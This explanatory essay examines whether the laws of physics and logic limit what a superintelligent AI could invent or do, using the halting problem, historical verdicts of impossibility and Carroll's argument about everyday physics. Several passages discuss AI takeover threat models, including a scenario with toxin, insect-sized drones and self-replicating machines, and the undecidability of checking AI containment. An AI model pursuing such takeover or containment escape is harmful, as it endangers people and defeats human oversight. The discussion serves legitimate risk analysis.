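# Physical impossibility as a limit on what a superintelligent AI could invent or do

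## The argument, and the kinds of impossibility it relies on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans, and large groups of them, at nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about what such a system could do. Some expect it to design weapons and machines that humanity could not resist, and to take control of the planet. Others expect it to cure ageing and end material scarcity. Sceptics of both predictions often reply that no inventor, not even a superintelligent AI, could build what the laws of nature forbid.

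In these debates, "capability" means what an agent can bring about, and "invention" means finding a design or method that nobody had before. An invention lets people do something new, but only something that nature already allowed. The Wright brothers, for example, found an arrangement of wings and engine that the laws of motion had always permitted.

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable the system must be. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do the work about ten times faster. The online essay *The Power of Intelligence* gives a more extreme definition, in which the system has arbitrarily large computing power, memory and bandwidth, restricted only by physical law. The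 extreme version suits a discussion of limits because anything that would stop such a system would also stop every weaker one.

### The argument in five steps

1. The laws of physics rule out some outcomes.
2. An AI's intelligence works through physical systems, such as chips, power supplies and motors, and does not change those laws.
3. So no AI, however intelligent, can bring those outcomes about.
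4. The feats that AI catastrophe scenarios need are among those outcomes.
5. So the scenarios fail.

Step 3 is the general claim that some things are beyond any AI because the laws of physics or logic rule them out. Steps 4 and 5 make up the reassuring claim that the feats in the catastrophe scenarios are among those things. Someone who wants to argue against hopes about AI rather than fears can keep the first three steps and put "curing ageing" or "ending scarcity" into the fourth.

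Almost nobody disputes the general claim, because it is close to a tautology. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox (2024) thinks that no machine, however intelligent, will ever transcend the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows a finite list of rules and has unlimited memory. Fox's reason for the first limit is that a machine is a physical device. To deny that, one has to suppose that some non-physical event inside the machine affects physical events outside it. Fox replies, following Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, that if researchers ever found such an event, they would take it for a newly discovered kind of physical event. When astronomers found that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain,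 physicists eventually concluded that they had the wrong laws rather than that Mercury was breaking the laws of physics.

The same move protects step 3 from any counterexample. If an AI one day did something impossible according to today's textbooks, the textbooks would be wrong and the general claim would still hold. Because no observation could overturn the claim, nobody can learn from it whether a particular machine, drug or weapon is physically impossible.

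Step 4 therefore has to supply the information, and it is a demanding premise. The general claim is that no AI brings about an outcome that physics or logic forbids. The reassuring claim is that every sequence of steps by which an AI could overpower humanity includes at least one such outcome. A critic who shows that one gadget in one story violates physics has refuted only that story. A single sequence with no forbidden steps would refute the reassuring claim, though it would not show that any AI could carry the sequence out.

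Some people draw a weaker conclusion from the same premises. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, describes a superintelligence advising a paperclip manufacturer. It predicts that the superintelligence, unable to overturn the laws of physics, would reinvent familiar advice about good equipment, economies of scale, and placing factories near energy and materials. That may well be right for paperclips, a trade that people already understand. But the prediction depends on the assumption that existing methods are near the best that physics allows, which would need a separate argument for medicine or weapons.

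### What "impossible" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what cannot happen or what someone cannot do, each true in its own sense of "cannot". Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature forbids it. A traveller cannot get from London to New York within an hour, because nobody has built a fast enough plane. A prisoner cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked. Four senses of "cannot" matter for the argument about AI.

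An outcome is logically impossible when its description contradicts itself or contradicts a theorem. Finding a largest prime number is an example, and it would remain impossible under any laws of nature. An outcome is physically impossible when it conflicts with the laws of physics. According to *The Epistemology of Modality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, something is physically possible with respect to a set of laws L if and only if it is logically consistent with L. A train that travels at 150 miles an hour is physically possible by this definition.

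Technological impossibility is weaker than physical impossibility. The laws of physics permit the outcome, but nobody yet has the knowledge or machines to produce it. Practical impossibility is weaker still. The technology exists, but a particular agent lacks the money, materials, time or access to use it. An outcome is feasible for an agent when that agent can achieve it with the knowledge, materials, energy and time it has.

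Each of the four kinds of impossibility implies the weaker ones, but not the reverse. Anything logically impossible is also physically impossible, and no technology can achieve what is physically impossible. Intelligence can overcome only the two weaker kinds. Invention can make technologically impossible things possible, and good planning often removes practical impossibilities. In the five-step argument, it is easy to confuse these kinds. Step 3 is true of logical and physical impossibility, but Step 4 often sounds plausible because the feat is technologically impossible today. For example, no engineer can now build from scratch a solar-powered factory the size of a cell that copies itself. If "impossible" changes meaning between the two steps, the conclusion does not follow.

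People also say "impossible" when they mean that they cannot imagine how anyone would do it. *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, presents the dispute as a dialogue. One side holds that nobody can do physically impossible things, however smart they are. The other replies with the example of a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans at the top of a tree because it has never conceived of arrows, ladders or helicopters. The first side answers that humans may differ from chimpanzees because they can at least imagine starships, so a starship built by something smarter would not surprise them the way a helicopter surprises a chimpanzee.

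Alexander then ran a small test in which he gave o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, a handful of photographs and asked where each was taken. It correctly placed a picture of bare rocks and a flag he had invented in Nepal, just north-east of Gorak Shep. But it guessed the Pacific Northwest for a close-up of a Michigan lawn, and it also failed to place a college dormitory room in California. Most people would have called the rock picture impossible too, so their sense of the impossible was a poor guide to how much information a photograph contains. The model failed on pictures that held very little information about their location, and skill did not make up for that. Humans can also do things that seem impossible to other humans. The essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* concedes that intelligence cannot override physics and then describes Trevor Rainbolt,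 a player who correctly placed a photograph of plain blue sky in Indonesia.

Physical impossibility is ambiguous because the L in the encyclopedia's definition could stand for the actual laws or for the laws as physicists now know them. The general claim concerns the actual laws, but every judgement about a concrete feat relies on the known ones. Fox remarks that physicists do not yet have the true laws and may never have them in full. In *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible even for it?*, the AI safety site AISafety.info notes that Newtonian gravity was well supported by observation until physicists found conditions in which it failed. It adds that a superintelligence that found a similar gap in today's theories might do things that people now believe are impossible.

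Revisions to physical theory can also rule out things once thought possible. Newton's mechanics sets no top speed, so a physicist in 1850 would have had no reason to think a faster-than-light signal was physically impossible. Relativity ruled it out half a century later. Without further qualification, "physically possible" means permitted by the actual laws of physics, whether or not anyone knows how to achieve it.

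### The halting problem

Mathematics rules out some things for any AI, however much matter or energy it has. The best-known example goes back to a 1936 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. A short proof shows that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Suppose that such a program exists, and call it H. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H always finishes, and prints "halts" if p stops on x and "loops" if it does not. We can then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D first runs H on p, with p's own text as the input. If H prints "halts", D loops forever. If H prints "loops", D stops.

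If D stops when it runs on its own text, H must have printed "loops", so H was wrong about D. If D runs for ever, H must have printed "halts", and was wrong again. Either way, this contradicts the assumption that H is never wrong. Mathematicians call this a diagonal proof because, in a table with all programs down the side and all program texts along the top, D reverses every entry on the diagonal. The proof holds no matter who wrote H, how clever the author was or how fast the computer runs.

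The theorem rules out only a checker that decides every case. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, an online essay about AI that improves its own code, points out that if "don't know" is an acceptable answer, programmers can write a series of ever more precise halting checkers, though each will still give that answer for infinitely many programs. An AI improving its own code needs to analyse only the particular programs it is considering, and it can try another design when it can't complete the analysis.

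Real computers also have finite memory. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^n different states, so if it runs for more than 2^n steps, it has repeated a state and will cycle forever. A larger machine could in principle determine whether it ever halts by counting its steps. For one kilobyte of memory, which is 8,192 bits, the count could reach about 10^2466, so the obstacle for actual machines is physical, because the count would take too much time and energy.

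Turing's theorem is about programs. Extending it to every device that nature permits requires the physical Church-Turing thesis, the assumption that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical process can compute. Fox argues for the thesis from quantum mechanics, which as far as anyone knows underlies every physical process. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though the computing resources required grow exponentially. The thesis is a well-supported empirical claim, but unlike Turing's theorem, it has not been proved.

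Logical limits apply to people as well as machines, including people who want to check an AI before they switch it on. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safely contained. For any program p, one can write a second program that runs p and then, if p stops, does something harmful. A perfect containment checker would have to determine whether p stops, and so would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The web page *Impossibility theorems in AI* collects similar results, including one on "unverifiability".

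Fox disputes how far such results go. They usually rely on Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Fox finds that the theorem cannot in general be applied to traits of machines, such as being contained or moral, so it is not necessarily impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait. Even if it is impossible, an inspector can refuse to approve any system whose designers cannot supply a proof. But the inspector must deal with whatever program arrives, whereas an AI pursuing a goal can often choose which problems to tackle. No well-known catastrophe scenario requires a program that decides halting in every case. The theorem therefore gives very little support to the reassuring claim, and it makes some kinds of safety checking harder.

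### Six feats, sorted

| Feat | Kind of obstacle | How settled the classification is |
|---|---|---|
| A perpetual motion machine | Physical, under the laws as known | Hardly disputed |
| A faster-than-light signal | Physical, under the laws as known | Firm, if relativity holds everywhere |
| A program that decides halting for all programs | Logical | Beyond dispute for programs; a thesis about nature for other devices |
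| Reversing ageing in a person | Technological | Disputed |
| A shell of solar collectors around the Sun | Technological, for a swarm of separate collectors | Mostly agreed; a rigid shell is another matter |
| Restoring the last copy of a book from its ashes | Practical at best, physical in many cases | Disputed, and dependent on the fire |

Thermodynamics and relativity rule out the feats in the first two entries. Neither feat is self-contradictory, so both are physically rather than logically impossible. Distant galaxies recede from the Earth faster than light because the space in between expands, but nobody can use that expansion to send a message faster than light.

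Ageing is harder to classify. The second law of thermodynamics does not make decay inevitable, though people sometimes argue that it does. By that law, disorder grows in an isolated system, but a living body takes in food and gives off heat, so it can repair itself while increasing the disorder of its surroundings. Every child also grows from cells that came from adult bodies, which is an existence proof (an example in nature that shows a kind of ability is possible) for resetting living cells to a youthful state. It does not show that anyone could do the same to a whole adult and keep the person intact. Where wear has destroyed the structures that hold a memory, repairing the tissue would not bring the memory back. Genewein and colleagues therefore leave the cure of ageing among the feats whose possibility general limits do not settle.

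AISafety.info classes a Dyson sphere as physically possible, but whether it is depends on how the solar collectors are arranged. A single rigid shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have to support its own weight against the Sun's gravity. In a steel shell, the stress would be about 3.5 × 10^12 pascals, several hundred times what the strongest steels can withstand, and no known material is strong enough. A swarm of separate collectors, each in its own orbit, avoids that problem, and no known physical law rules it out. A sphere of that radius has an area of about 2.8 × 10^23 square metres, so Mercury alone, with a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms, would provide a little over a kilogram of material per square metre. Whether any agent could take a planet apart, and how long it would need, are questions about feasibility.

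The burnt book is the oddest of the six cases. Most physicists think the basic laws preserve information, so the complete state of the ash, smoke, air and light after a fire determines the state of the book before it. In that sense the text still exists. But an hour after the fire, some of its light may be more than a billion kilometres away, and nothing sent after it can catch up. An agent that arrives late can work only with what stayed behind. Sometimes that is enough to recover part of a text, as when researchers used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages inside the carbonised scrolls of Herculaneum. If the ash has been stirred and scattered, though, what remains may be consistent with an enormous number of different texts. The agent could still print the right one, since no physical law forbids any particular string of letters, but it could not know which one was right.

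### Who has made the argument, and against what

An early version of the argument was aimed at runaway growth in machine intelligence rather than at today's catastrophe scenarios. *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), gave six arguments against a technological singularity, the point at which a machine begins to redesign itself and its intelligence grows exponentially. Two of the six concern limits. Walsh asserted that there are physical limits, such as the speed of light and the impossibility of knowing when a given atom will decay, and logical ones, since no growth in computing power makes an undecidable problem decidable. He added that intelligence might also have limits that emerge from its own complexity, as the size of primate brains seems to cap the size of their social groups, at between 100 and 250 stable relationships for humans. He still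 expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that the limits exist but may be so far off that no one would notice them. The ceiling of a task is the best performance that any agent could reach, however intelligent, and the headroom is the distance from present human performance to that ceiling. Checkers has a known ceiling, because programmers solved the game in 2007 and no amount of intelligence can improve on perfect play. For intelligence in general, Walsh saw no reason to think that the ceiling is either near the human level or far above it. Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy measured the headroom for any task.

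Walsh and Yampolskiy's exchange over diminishing returns is also inconclusive, because whether diminishing returns impose a ceiling depends on how fast they diminish. Walsh imagined a machine in which each improvement is half the size of the one before. The total 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 2, so the machine would improve for ever without getting beyond twice its starting level. Yampolskiy answered with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose terms also shrink towards zero but whose total grows without bound.

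Yampolskiy is right that a system can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, but other parts of his reply are weaker. He suggested that physical constants might change over time, which physicists have not established for any fundamental constant. He also suggested that quantum computers or some undiscovered "hypercomputation" might escape the limits of today's machines. Quantum computers are faster at certain tasks, but, as Fox explains, they cannot compute any function that a Turing machine cannot. Hypercomputation would require the physical Church-Turing thesis to be false.

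The physicist and AI researcher Dan Roberts comes closer to the reassuring claim in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that extreme scenarios of AI risk deal in what is logically possible, and that attention to physics can "cut off the very long tail". For example, a computer that kept growing would collapse into a black hole at around 10^37 graphics processors, so no AI could have unlimited computing power. Roberts then asks whether this limit rules out any of the powers that people worry AI could have, and his answers do not help step 4. He sees no clear obstacle from physics to an AI that reasons over all human knowledge or creates new technologies. He writes that he does not know whether physics would prevent an AI from using the internet to synthesise artificial life, or from simulating a person so exactly that it could hold the simulation hostage. He concludes that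 the physical limits probably do not matter if AI is an extremely transformative technology, and probably do if one imagines it as infinitely powerful, but hardly any catastrophe scenario requires infinite power.

Genewein and colleagues set out the general claim more systematically in a report that first appeared in June 2026 and was revised in November. It includes a table of six limitations on any superintelligence, two of which are strict prohibitions. The first, fundamental physics, covers the speed of light, the least energy a computer must spend to erase information, and upper bounds on the speed of computing and on the information that a finite region can hold. The second, logic, covers the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, by which any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within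 it.

The remaining four have more to do with time, resources and knowledge. Experiments have to run in real time when nobody can simulate the system precisely enough, as with the weather, living organisms and economies. Finite energy and space rule out some logically conceivable arrangements of matter, and even the permitted ones take time and resources to build. Finite measurement precision and incomplete knowledge restrict prediction and control. Last, some problems that a computer can solve in principle take too long in practice, though Genewein and colleagues add that the time bounds often describe the worst case and that approximate solutions often do much better. These four limits slow an agent down or make it settle for less. Whether they make a task impossible depends on the task and on how long the agent can wait.

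The same report describes AIXI, a theoretical upper limit on intelligence as a whole. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as evidence comes in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent has a higher average reward across all computable environments when they are weighted the same way. No computer can run AIXI because the calculation it requires is uncomputable, so real systems can only approach its performance. The limit applies to average performance over every conceivable task, so it doesn't help an engineer answer a question about one drug or one machine.

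Genewein and colleagues acknowledge in the caption of their table that the limitations "do not easily allow for making predictions" about concrete capabilities, such as curing ageing, simulating full human brains, and restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity. This counts equally against citing the limits to dismiss such feats and assuming that a superintelligence would accomplish them.

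The best-known pessimists accept the general claim too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would lead to human extinction. They address the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics in Chapter 6, according to the book's companion web page *Resources for Chapter 6*. Their closing story stays within the laws of physics. They explain on another page of the site, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, that the story shows technology pushed close to the limits of what is physically possible. It includes computers the size of stars, hydrogen lifted out of the Sun for fuel, and oceans that boil as they carry off waste heat.

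Yudkowsky and Soares reject step 4. They write that it does not matter how close to the limits a superintelligence could get, and part of their list supports this. One weapon in the story is botulinum toxin, which a bacterium already makes, and for delivery they point out that drones the size of small insects already exist. A proof that nobody can lift hydrogen out of a star would not rule out the toxin or the drones. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* they add that modest advantages have often been decisive between groups of humans, with the Spanish conquistadors as their example. If they are right, an AI could win a conflict while far below every physical limit.

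Rejecting step 4 does not by itself establish Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they use algae and other living cells as existence proofs for microscopic factories, but grant that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed. An alga shows that matter can form a solar-powered machine that copies itself in less than a day. Their scenario also requires an AI that could design and build such machines with the knowledge, materials, energy and time available to it, before anyone stopped it.

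## How sure we can be that something is impossible

People judge a feat impossible based on the laws of physics as they are known so far. Some confident judgements of this kind were proved wrong within a few decades, while others have stood for centuries. Popular lists of the wrong ones often shorten or reword them, leaving out cautions and exceptions that help to show what kind of mistake each person made.

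### Three verdicts that failed

In the second volume of his *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835), the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never, by any means, be able to study the chemical composition of celestial bodies. He reasoned that we can observe them only by sight, so a blind species could have no astronomy, however intelligent it was. He thought sight could reveal their shapes, distances, sizes and motions, but not their chemistry or true average temperatures.

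The English version in the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction* conveys this verdict fairly, but it joins sentences from several pages and leaves out the cautions between them. Comte warned that anyone who tried to fix the limits of knowledge in detail would almost inevitably set them too near or too far. His rule was that people will sooner or later answer any question that depends in the end on visual observation, that they should give up a question that plainly needs some other kind of observation, and that they should suspend judgement if neither is clear.

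The physicist Gustav Kirchhoff and the chemist Robert Bunsen found the missing method in 1859, two years after Comte died. Each element, as a gas, absorbs light at its own set of wavelengths, which leaves dark lines in the spectrum. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of these lines in sunlight two decades before Comte wrote, but nobody knew what they meant until Kirchhoff matched them to elements in the laboratory. The answer came through visual observation after all, and by his own rule Comte should have suspended judgement. He was right that astronomers had only light to work with, but he underestimated how much they could learn from it.

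Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, doubted that people would ever fly in heavier-than-air machines without some great discovery. In a sentence that later writers quote from his 1906 book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he wrote that nobody could build a practicable machine for long-distance flight from the substances, machinery and forces then known, and that the case for this was as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact can be. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* repeated the sentence in slightly different words after Harry Atwood flew between those cities in 1911. In his next sentence, Newcomb made exceptions for a substance a hundred times as strong as steel together with an unsuspected force, or for a way to reverse gravity. According to Today in Science History, he had written in October 1903 that the twentieth century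 would quite likely see natural forces that let people fly between continents. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later in a machine made of wood, cloth and wire, with a petrol engine.

Newcomb's main argument was geometric. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold and its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. The arithmetic is correct, but lift also grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine can carry the extra load by flying about 41% faster. The argument also applies only to enlarged copies of a single design, as Newcomb conceded when Alexander Graham Bell pointed it out.

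The rest of Newcomb's argument was an incomplete survey of materials and engines. He considered steel, cloth and wire, driven by electricity or steam, but left out the petrol engine. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) he had asked for a metal so light that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet that size weighs about 1.08 tonnes, and factories already sold aluminium. He also wanted the sheet to be as stiff as a board, which aluminium that thin is not, but the Wrights got their stiffness from struts and wires.

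Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in the Otago Daily Times, reports him as saying that experiments had proved the hope of releasing great energy this way to be "moonshine". Popular books quote a longer sentence, but the website *Quotes By and About Rutherford* warns that his sayings change with time and country. In a broadcast lecture he claimed only that there seemed little prospect of a new source of power from the processes he had described.

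He was right about those processes. Experimenters fired protons at light atoms such as lithium. A proton carrying less than one million electronvolts (an electronvolt, or eV, is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt) released about 17 million when it hit a nucleus. But far more than 99.9999% of the protons missed, so the apparatus consumed much more energy than it released. In 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Physicists soon showed that the split releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The first reactor ran in 1942 and needed no proton beam.

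All three men went through the methods they knew and found that none would work, but they had no law that ruled out the result itself. Flight and atomic energy even existed in nature already, since birds fly and radium gives off heat for centuries without fuel.

### Perpetual motion and faster-than-light signals

Popular accounts often cite the Paris Academy of Sciences, which in 1775 refused to examine any more designs for perpetual motion machines. Marie Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, confirms that the ban covered perpetual motion, along with trisecting angles and squaring the circle (constructing a square with the same area as a given circle). But the minutes of 3 May 1775, which she prints, mention only squaring the circle by name, along with "some other" similar subjects. A paper by a valet of the Duke of Orléans prompted the decision. He claimed that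 π equals 256/81, or about 3.16, and defined the square root of a quantity as one-eighth of it.

The Academy had no proof. By Jacob's account, it had received more than 300 papers on the circle since 1686, and three of its four stated reasons concerned the people who sent them: correcting them did no good, they believed governments had promised a reward, and the obsession had ruined families. The other reason was mathematical, but it extended a result about sectors of circles to the whole circle without proof. Ferdinand Lindemann did not complete the proof that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass until 1882. The Academy was right, but its grounds were not much better than those of Newcomb, who compared flight to squaring the circle because people had long tried both in vain.

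Physicists gained better grounds for ruling out perpetual motion in the 1840s, when they established that energy is conserved. Inventors often proposed a wheel with weights that swing outwards on one side, so that it seems always to be heavier there. When a weight of mass m falls through a height h, gravity does work mgh on it, and the wheel must do the same amount of work to lift it back. Over a full turn the two cancel, however the weights are arranged, and the wheel loses a little energy to friction. In general, a machine that has returned to its starting state holds the same energy as before, so the energy for any work it did must have come from outside it.

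A subtler kind of perpetual motion machine conserves energy. An example is a ship that runs on heat from the sea and leaves cooler water behind it. A kilogram of seawater gives up about 4,000 joules when it cools by one degree, so the sea could supply a huge amount of energy. The second law of thermodynamics rules out the ship because it would have no colder place to dump waste heat. At 15 °C, taking 4,000 joules from the water lowers its entropy, a measure of disorder, by about 14 joules per kelvin, and nothing else in the process makes up for that decrease. The law is statistical, so the chance of this happening with one kilogram of water is not exactly zero, but it is only about 1 in e^(10^24), a number with more than 10^23 digits. All proposed ways around the law have failed, including the most famous, Maxwell's demon.

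Radium once seemed to be an exception to energy conservation. In his chapter on flight, Newcomb described it as almost embodying perpetual motion, since it gave off heat even in extreme cold. Physicists later traced the heat to energy stored in the nucleus. Explaining it required a new branch of physics, but energy conservation still held. The law has no simple form for the expanding universe as a whole, but that doesn't help anyone build an engine on Earth.

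The ban on faster-than-light signals follows from relativity. Suppose a signal covers a distance Δx in a time Δt, at a speed u greater than the speed of light c. For an observer moving at speed v in the same direction, relativity gives the time between sending and arrival as

Δt′ = γΔt(1 − uv/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

This is negative whenever uv is greater than c². A signal at twice the speed of light therefore arrives before it leaves, according to anyone moving in the same direction at more than half the speed of light. If every observer could send such signals, two of them could arrange for a reply to arrive before the question was sent. The derivation doesn't depend on what carries the signal, so it covers methods nobody has thought of.

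In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy seemed to show neutrinos, particles that barely interact with matter, travelling faster than light by one part in 40,000. They appeared to arrive from a laboratory 730 kilometres away about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. At that speed, neutrinos from a star that astronomers saw explode in 1987, about 168,000 light-years away, would have arrived about four years before its light. They arrived only a few hours before it, as expected, because light takes longer to escape an exploding star. The two groups of neutrinos had very different energies, so this comparison did not rule out the OPERA result. The OPERA team then found a badly connected optical cable, and the effect disappeared.

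The impossibility claims that proved wrong amounted to "no method we know of works", whereas these two claims follow from a tested law that applies to every method. Citing a law is not enough, because Newcomb cited one that ruled out flight only when combined with assumptions about shape, speed and engines. Conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion wheel of any design.

### Clarke's first law

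In his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke attributed some wrong verdicts of impossibility to failures of nerve, in which the expert had the facts but would not accept what they implied. His example is Newcomb, since earlier writers had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. In a failure of imagination, the expert doesn't allow for decisive facts that are still undiscovered. Rutherford's verdict is one, since nobody knew about uranium fission in 1933. Comte's falls in between, because people knew about the dark lines but not what they meant.

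Clarke's first law holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible, and "very probably wrong" to call it impossible. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Clarke's Laws* treats his laws as guidelines for writers and forecasters.

Clarke's first law says that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. As a claim about how often such scientists are wrong, it does badly on perpetual motion. Jacob reports that the mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who was 57 in 1775, led the academicians who wanted to ban papers on squaring the circle. He was distinguished, elderly by Clarke's standard, and right, as is every eminent physicist over thirty who has dismissed a perpetual motion machine or a faster-than-light radio. The law fits best when experts reject something because they see no way to do it, but even then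 the evidence for "very probably" comes from a biased sample.

Collections of mistaken claims of impossibility are biased because they leave out the correct ones. Suppose scientists declare 1,000 things impossible and are right about 970. Someone who collects the memorable mistakes ends up with 30 examples of scientists being wrong and none of them being right. Few people would compile the other 970, because correct rejections make dull stories. The Academy's 300 papers on the circle are a rare case where a historian has counted the rejections, and all were correct. Retelling adds a second bias when it drops the exceptions from a quotation, making the claim more absolute than the original.

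A claim that something is impossible may still be wrong even if nobody has refuted it so far, and some such claims survive only because nobody has tried hard to refute them. This is less of a worry for perpetual motion machines, which inventors have tried to build for centuries, than for technologies that hardly anyone has studied.

### Could a superintelligence find new physics?

Even when a tested law implies that something is impossible, that conclusion doesn't hold if the law is wrong. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* raises this possibility and gives the example of faster-than-light travel, which would let a superintelligence affect places that its light signals could not reach.

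There is a serious case that a superintelligent AI could discover new physics and use it to build things we cannot design today. Physicists know that their theories are incomplete, because they cannot say what dark matter is or why the universe holds so much more matter than antimatter, and they have no complete quantum theory of gravity. Past revolutions in physics also led to new technology. Physicists in 1900 had no theory that would have let them design a transistor, a laser or a nuclear reactor. A system that far exceeded the best human physicists might notice discrepancies in data they already have, or design better experiments.

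A new theory has to agree with every experiment that the old one passed. Relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, but for an airliner at 250 metres per second the two differ by only about one part in two trillion in the energy of motion, and engineers still use Newton's. A new theory can remove limits, but it can also add them, as relativity did with the speed of light. So the fact that physicists have been wrong before is no particular reason to expect that the next theory will permit whatever someone hopes for or fears.

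Relativity is a convenient example, though, because quantum theory also kept the successes of older physics and yet made many new things possible at ordinary energies. The physicist Sean Carroll tries to answer whether another revolution could do the same. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), he argues that physicists have good reason to think they completely know the laws underlying everyday life. By everyday life he means energies up to about 10^9 eV per particle, which covers biology, chemistry and ordinary technology, but not black holes, the early universe or dark matter. For comparison, breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV, and fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen releases about 1.8 × 10^7 eV.

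His argument runs as follows.

1. The laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective quantum field theory, meaning a theory of particles and forces that holds below some stated energy.
2. One such theory, the Core Theory, agrees with all the data in this range. It combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity.
3. Within this framework, physicists could modify the Core Theory only by changing how its known fields behave or by adding new fields.
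4. Changes to the known fields would be too small to matter.
5. New fields would be too heavy, too weak or too rare to matter.
6. So the laws underlying everyday life are completely known.

Unlike Newton's law of gravity, an effective field theory, the framework in premise 1, comes with a cutoff energy above which it may fail. Newton's law contains no hint of where it fails. It fails for strong gravity, but it could also have failed for very weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter, and only experiments could tell. If quantum mechanics, relativity and locality (roughly, that distant events don't affect each other directly) all hold, then any deeper theory should look like an effective field theory at low energies. Carroll admits that this result is not rigorous and that each assumption might be only approximately true.

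Premise 4 relies on a simple estimate. Colliders have explored collisions between individual particles up to about 10^11 eV, so the cutoff can safely be set there. Unknown physics above the cutoff adds terms to the equations, and these terms shrink as the ratio of the energy in question to the cutoff falls. For a chemical reaction at 10 eV, the ratio is 10^-10, and a term that depends on its square has a relative size of about 10^-20. This assumes that the terms' coefficients are not enormous. Physicists call that expectation naturalness, and it has failed before, most famously for the energy of empty space. But that energy turned out far smaller than expected, and for the estimate to fail here, some coefficient would have to be vastly larger than expected.

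For premise 5, Carroll uses crossing symmetry, a rule implying that if an unknown particle interacted with electrons strongly enough to matter in daily life, collisions between electrons and their antiparticles would also produce it. Physicists measured how fast the Z boson decays, which depends on how many kinds of light, weakly interacting particles it can decay into. They calculated 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds, close to the three kinds of neutrino already known. Neutrinos have almost no effect on us, since only about one of the roughly 10^21 that pass through a person in a lifetime interacts with the body. Much heavier particles could have gone undetected in colliders, but if they made up all the dark matter, there would be at most about three per litre.

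Experiments also leave little room for undiscovered forces. They rule out any stronger than gravity at distances above a tenth of a millimetre. At a thousandth of a millimetre, a new force could be a billion times as strong as gravity, but it would still have only about 10^-27 of the strength of electromagnetism.

Many people object that scientists have always thought they were nearly finished. *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, suggests that the ancient Greeks and the physicists after Newton would have said much the same as Carroll. Carroll had already replied to this objection on his own blog, in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood* (2010). He points out that in 1900 known physics could not explain why the Sun shines or why tables are solid, whereas today nobody can name an everyday phenomenon that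 conflicts with the known laws. This is a good reply, but it depends on people recognising a conflict, and before 1900 few people thought of the solidity of tables as a problem for physics.

Carroll himself lists some loopholes. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produced it and a melon did not. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully. The outcomes of quantum measurements might follow some hidden pattern, or the world might not be entirely physical. He had earlier claimed that non-physical influences on matter would overthrow everything physicists have learned. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) criticises this as an exaggeration, since many results of quantum field theory have nothing to do with the question. That criticism seems right. It means that an exception would overturn less of physics than Carroll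 claimed, but it isn't evidence that an exception exists.

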